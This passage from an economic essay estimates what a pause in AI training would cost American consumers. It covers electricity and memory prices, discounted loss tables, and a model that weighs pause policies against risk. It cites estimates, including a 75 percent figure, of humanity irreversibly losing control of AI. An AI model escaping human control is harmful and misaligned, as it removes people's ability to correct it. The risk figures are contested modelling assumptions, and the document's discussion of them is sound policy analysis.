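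This evidence may be a poor guide to the next few years, because a data center lowers rates only if the grid can supply it cheaply. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?* notes that shortages of turbines and transformers are making new supply harder to build. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) reports that average US electricity prices rose 2.5 percent faster than inflation in 2025.

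The strongest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the grid operator for an area that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and the price it pays reached a record for 2025/26. E3, an energy consulting firm, attributes about half of the increase to growing demand, mainly from data centers. These payments are only one part of a household's bill. In Texas, government forecasters think data centers could raise wholesale prices by nearly 80 percent by 2027 if demand grows quickly, according to *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026).

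### How much a training pause would relieve

If companies moved the chips freed by a pause to inference, consumers would save little at first. A busy chip uses a lot of electricity whether it is training a model or answering questions, and its memory stays in the data center either way. Computers and electricity would become cheaper only if companies bought fewer new chips and built fewer data centers.

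Whether AI companies delayed orders for new chips would depend partly on their users. OpenAI could roughly double its inference without buying anything, by using the chips freed from training. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reports that American AI compute capacity more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If demand for inference tripled each year, OpenAI's users would take seven or eight months to use up the extra capacity, and the company could put off new orders until then. But if it cut prices and users took up the capacity immediately, it would have no reason to delay.

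Even a small fall in orders could help people who buy phones and computers. About 70 percent of DRAM, the main working memory in both, goes to servers and AI chips. If those orders fell by a tenth, manufacturers could sell another 7 percent of their output to other customers, who currently get about 30 percent. That would increase those customers' supply by almost a quarter, and possibly by more, because the specialized memory in AI chips uses about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory.

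Prices would still take time to come down because manufacturers would have to switch production lines. 研外之意 quotes Intel's chief executive as saying in February that two large memory suppliers expected no relief before 2028. A six-month pause might end before shoppers noticed any difference.

Electricity bills would respond even more slowly, because utilities usually need a regulator's approval to change their rates. If technology companies canceled data centers after a utility had built power lines for them, the utility might charge its other customers for the lines. In places with plenty of spare capacity, fewer data centers could raise rates slightly, since fewer customers would share the fixed costs.

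The data center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would probably lower laptop prices more than a training pause would, but also leave chatbot users worse off.

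## Adding up the cost of short, long and indefinite pauses

The total cost of a pause is the gap between the forecasts with and without it, added up year by year:

Cost = sum over all years t of (Sₜ − Pₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Sₜ is the surplus consumers would get in year t without a pause, Pₜ is the surplus they would get with one, and r is the discount rate, which makes later losses count for less. The sum has to continue after the pause ends, for as long as Sₜ and Pₜ differ. Pₜ may exceed Sₜ in some years, because cheaper laptops would raise Pₜ, and so would developers using their research chips to serve customers.

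### One year without better models

American users' surplus was $183 billion a year in July 2026, up 58 percent from a year earlier, according to the tracker run by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Suppose it would grow another 58 percent by July 2027 if training continued, but only 25 percent during a pause, as more people took up existing models.

The 25 percent is roughly the past year's growth in users, though the tracker supports it only indirectly. Dividing $183 billion by twelve months and by an average valuation just under $124.50 gives about 123 million users, up from 98.8 million in July 2025.

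If surplus rises in a straight line, its average over the year is halfway between its starting and final values:

- without a pause, ($183 billion + $289 billion) ÷ 2 = $236 billion
- with a pause, ($183 billion + $229 billion) ÷ 2 = $206 billion

The pause would therefore cost $30 billion, while a ban on all AI tools would cost the whole $236 billion. The $30 billion comes to about $18 a month per user, but most users would lose much less because a minority account for most of the surplus.

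The result depends heavily on how much surplus grows during the pause:

| Growth in surplus during the pause | Loss over the year |
|---|---|
| −10%, if developers raise prices or retire popular models | $62 billion |
| 0% | $53 billion |
| 10% | $44 billion |
| 25% | $30 billion |
| 40%, if people also learn to use existing models better | $16 billion |
| 58% | None |

The 58 percent growth figure is also uncertain. If the 2025 survey stopped at $400 rather than $500, comparable growth was closer to 35 percent, and the loss would be about $9 billion. If average valuations stayed flat without a pause, as they roughly did between March and July 2026, only the number of users would grow, and a pause would cost almost nothing by this measure. But some people start using AI because it has improved, so 25 percent may be too high for a year without new models.

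These figures are only an illustration for American chatbot users. They leave out other countries, business profits, and any medicines or economic growth that later models would bring.

### How the cost grows with the length of the pause

In the illustration, the gap between the two paths widens by about $60 billion a year. A pause twice as long therefore costs four times as much, because the gap lasts twice as long and is twice as wide on average. For a pause of T years, the loss before it ends is ½ × $60 billion × T².

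| Length of pause | Loss during the pause | Discounted at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Six months | $7.5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| One year | $30 billion | $29 billion |
| Two years | $121 billion | $110 billion |
| Ten years | $3.0 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Forever | No limit | $13 trillion |

The last two rows assume that each year of progress would be worth as much to users as the one before, which nobody can know, so they aren't forecasts. If better models stopped adding value after ten years, the discounted cost of a permanent pause would be about $6.5 trillion instead of $13 trillion. With no such limit and a discount rate of 3 percent, it would be $69 trillion.

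Anthropic recently tried something like the shortest of these pauses. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a six-week delay to one stage of training, like Anthropic's, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

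Rules about how companies use new models could matter more. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model in its AI research. Lifland projects that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If consumer products were also delayed by five months, American users in the illustration would lose about $25 billion a year for as long as the delay lasted.

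Supporters of a pause might want a much longer one. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chatbots could still improve during those ten years, so the $3 trillion could greatly overstate what users would lose under such a plan.

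### What happens after the pause

A pause can cost more after it ends than while it lasts. When a one-year pause ends, users in the illustration are getting $60 billion a year less than they would have without it. The total cost depends on how quickly that gap closes. The table shows three possibilities over the five years from the start of the pause.

| After a one-year pause | Five-year cost | Discounted at 7 percent |
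|---|---|---|
| Models catch up immediately | $30 billion | $29 billion |
| Models stay a year behind | $272 billion | $227 billion |
| Progress stalls for two more years, and models stay three years behind | $634 billion | $514 billion |

The number of users couldn't keep growing at its current rate for all five years, because it would soon exceed the number of working-age adults. That hardly affects the comparison, since user growth is the same in the scenarios with and without the pause.

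*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would probably cause a long stall. It says the two basic causes of AI progress are better chips, which arrive steadily, and growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. Once investors lose confidence, the process would be hard to restart, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter." Progress would then depend on chips alone.

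KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. This is a good argument against fearing a permanent halt, but even investors who remember AI could take several years to return.

The best argument for a quick recovery is that computing power could keep accumulating during a pause. The economist Li Gan models this effect over the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that this period would last 18 months at full speed.

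In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year and research speed doubles. AI also speeds up its own development, but that affects both paths in the same way and drops out of the comparison. On this scale, the research needed to reach the endpoint is:

2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units

After a 12-month pause at the start, the company resumes at twice its original speed. The remaining time u, in months, then satisfies:

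2 × (2^(u/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives u = 11.2 months. The company would finish in month 23.2, which is 5.2 months late after a 12-month pause. The first better model would still arrive a year late, and the company would make up the time gradually.

Gan assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the rules, which is exactly what wolajacy doubts. Changing that assumption in the same equations gives very different delays:

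| Growth of compute | Delay at the endpoint after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months throughout | 5.2 months |
| Doubles once during the pause, then every six months | 8.4 months |
| Stops during the pause, then doubles every six months | 12 months |
| Stops during the pause, then doubles only once a year | 16.5 months |

The first row is the most plausible for a pause of a few months, because companies contract for most of their chips well in advance. The later rows become more likely if a pause lasts several years, because it would outlast many of those contracts and investors would have to decide whether to pay for more chips without knowing when anyone could train on them. A fixed end date would probably help, since investors could plan for it.

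Users would benefit from fast catch-up after a pause. But the AI Futures Project, like Bostrom, worries about a sudden jump, though its concern is a jump caused by compute left unused under an international agreement.

### More chips now or better models later

Gan's model also shows how users could gain from a pause at first and lose from it later. The monthly value of the service is:

Service value = √(model quality × customer compute)

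Doubling either quality or compute raises the value by 41 percent. Because of the square root, each extra chip adds less than the one before. The result is an index of how much service people get, not a sum of money, so it can't be added to the $30 billion.

At full speed, customers get 45 percent of the company's compute, capability research gets 50 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. Model quality rises tenfold over the 18 months. If a pause begins at the start and customers get all the compute, service value rises at once by a factor of:

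√(1.00 ÷ 0.45) = 1.49

Users therefore gain 49 percent immediately. Without the pause, they would have less compute but steadily better models. Gan's equations give the full-speed quality after t months, relative to the start, as:

Quality = 1 ÷ [1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

The full-speed path overtakes the pause when better quality makes up for the smaller share of compute. That happens after 13.0 months, when quality reaches 1/0.45 = 2.22 times its starting level. Total compute grows equally on both paths, so it doesn't affect the date.

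A 12-month pause would end just before that point. The table sets full-speed service at the start to 100 and leaves out growth in total compute.

| Month | Full speed | 12-month all-inference pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 149 |
| 6 | 112 | 149 |
| 12, before training resumes | 140 | 149 |
| 12, after training resumes | 140 | 100 |
| 18 | 316 | 130 |
| 24 | 316 | 316 |

Users get more service throughout the pause, and all of their loss comes afterward, when the company takes back the chips and its models are still a year behind. Over the whole two years, the equations imply a loss of about 26 percent of service value. Over five years the loss is about 1.9 percent, because compute keeps growing and most of the five-year total comes in the later years.

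These results depend on when the pause begins. If it started in month 10, when progress was faster, the full-speed path would overtake the paused one in less than six months. In Gan's slower scenario, where the whole period takes 36 months, a pause at the start would leave users ahead for almost 29 months.

Customers also have to be able to use the extra chips. In a companion paper on how companies divide their compute, Gan limits the share that can serve customers. If that limit were the 45 percent they already had, the immediate gain of 49 percent would disappear, and the 12-month pause would reduce two-year service value by about 33 percent instead of 26. If customers started with 27 percent, the most that Anthropic's paying customers received in early 2026, and could use all the compute, the immediate gain would be 92 percent.

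The designer, who sends only a few questions a day, would probably notice a smaller gain than the formula suggests, while a programmer who often reaches the usage limit would notice a larger one.

### Policies that put safety first

Gan's main proposals are worse for users than an all-inference pause because they use customers' chips for safety research. The company first spends up to a year using all its compute for safety, which leaves none for customers. It then resumes its original development schedule. After a year its compute has quadrupled, so the same development research takes one-eighth of its chips instead of half, which leaves more for safety.

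In the strictest version, all the remaining chips go to safety research and customers get no service until month 30. They lose all of the two-year service value and 13 percent of the five-year value. In the version with the smallest losses that meets the same monthly limit on risk, the safety phase lasts seven and a half months. Customers then get 38.9 percent of the compute and lose 52 percent of the two-year value and 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

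Neither version keeps existing systems available. Both resemble a temporary deployment ban followed by slower development, so their costs are a poor estimate of what a pause that protects current services would cost. A milder option is to stop capability research for a year, give its chips to safety research and leave customers with their usual 45 percent of the chips.

The table compares these policies. Gan provides the risks and the losses for the two safety-first policies. The losses for the two ordinary pauses are calculated here from Gan's equations and chosen starting dates, which are month 10 for the all-inference pause and month 1.5 for the pause with safety research.

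| Policy | Loss of two-year service | Loss of five-year service | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| All-inference pause, 12 months | 24% | 2.5% | 63% |
| Pause with safety research, 12 months | 36% | 2.6% | 20% |
| Cheapest safety-first policy | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Strictest safety-first policy | 100% | 13% | 2% |

The two ordinary pauses cost users almost the same over five years, but one reduces the risk by 12 percentage points and the other by 55. If Gan is roughly right, how a company uses its research chips during a pause matters much more for safety than for consumers' long-run losses.

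### Weighing the cost against the risk

The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment of the chance that humanity would irreversibly lose control of AI during the 18 months at full speed. AI researchers in surveys Gan cites put the danger far lower, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan also assumes that one month of safety research, at the usual share of compute, removes 8.3 percent of all later risk, but nobody has measured the real figure.

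Gan does not combine lost services and risk into a single number. A rough way to do so is to multiply the five-year value of services by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, since nearly all of those services come after the dangerous period. If the value of services at full speed is set to 100, the full-speed policy scores 100 × 0.25 = 25. The all-inference pause scores about 36, the pause with safety research 78, the safety-first policy that loses the least service value 88, and the strictest safety-first policy 85. At these odds, even someone who cared only about good AI services should want a pause.

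For some policies, the conclusion holds even if the risk is much lower. If each pause removed the same proportion of the danger, the pause with safety research would break even when the risk from full-speed development was about 3 percent, and the all-inference pause would break even at about 8 percent. Both thresholds account only for lost services, not human lives.

Charles Jones includes the value of life in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), one of the papers that Gan builds on. Suppose another year of AI development would permanently raise consumption by a fraction g but carry a chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth $240,000 to someone who consumes $40,000 a year, v is 6. Development is then worth continuing if:

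g > δ × v

At a 1 percent risk, δ × v is 6 percent, which is less than a 10 percent gain, so people should accept the risk. At a 2 percent risk, δ × v is 12 percent, so they should stop. People should also become more cautious as they get richer, because another dollar adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. But a technology that greatly reduced deaths from disease could justify much more risk than one that only raised incomes, which is why Bostrom's argument leads to such different conclusions from a forecast about chatbots.

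The same rule applies to a pause. If a one-year pause left American users permanently worse off by $60 billion a year, the loss would be about 0.3 percent of the roughly $20 trillion that American consumers spend each year. Dividing by 6 gives 0.05 percent, so the pause would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2,000. If the pause instead permanently cost 18 percent of consumption, as in the forecast of explosive growth, it would have to reduce the risk by 3 percentage points.

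So a large consumer cost doesn't by itself defeat the case for a pause. Someone who expects AI to bring explosive growth may also think it dangerous enough that a year's delay would reduce the risk by much more than 3 points. People who never use AI would benefit from that reduction too.

A small consumer cost doesn't justify a pause either, because the pause might leave safety unchanged or make it worse. According to Gan, if safety research accomplished nothing, a 12-month pause that began after about month 13 would increase the risk of catastrophe, because people would spend another year using models that were already dangerous. Spending that year on slower development instead, by cutting research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.
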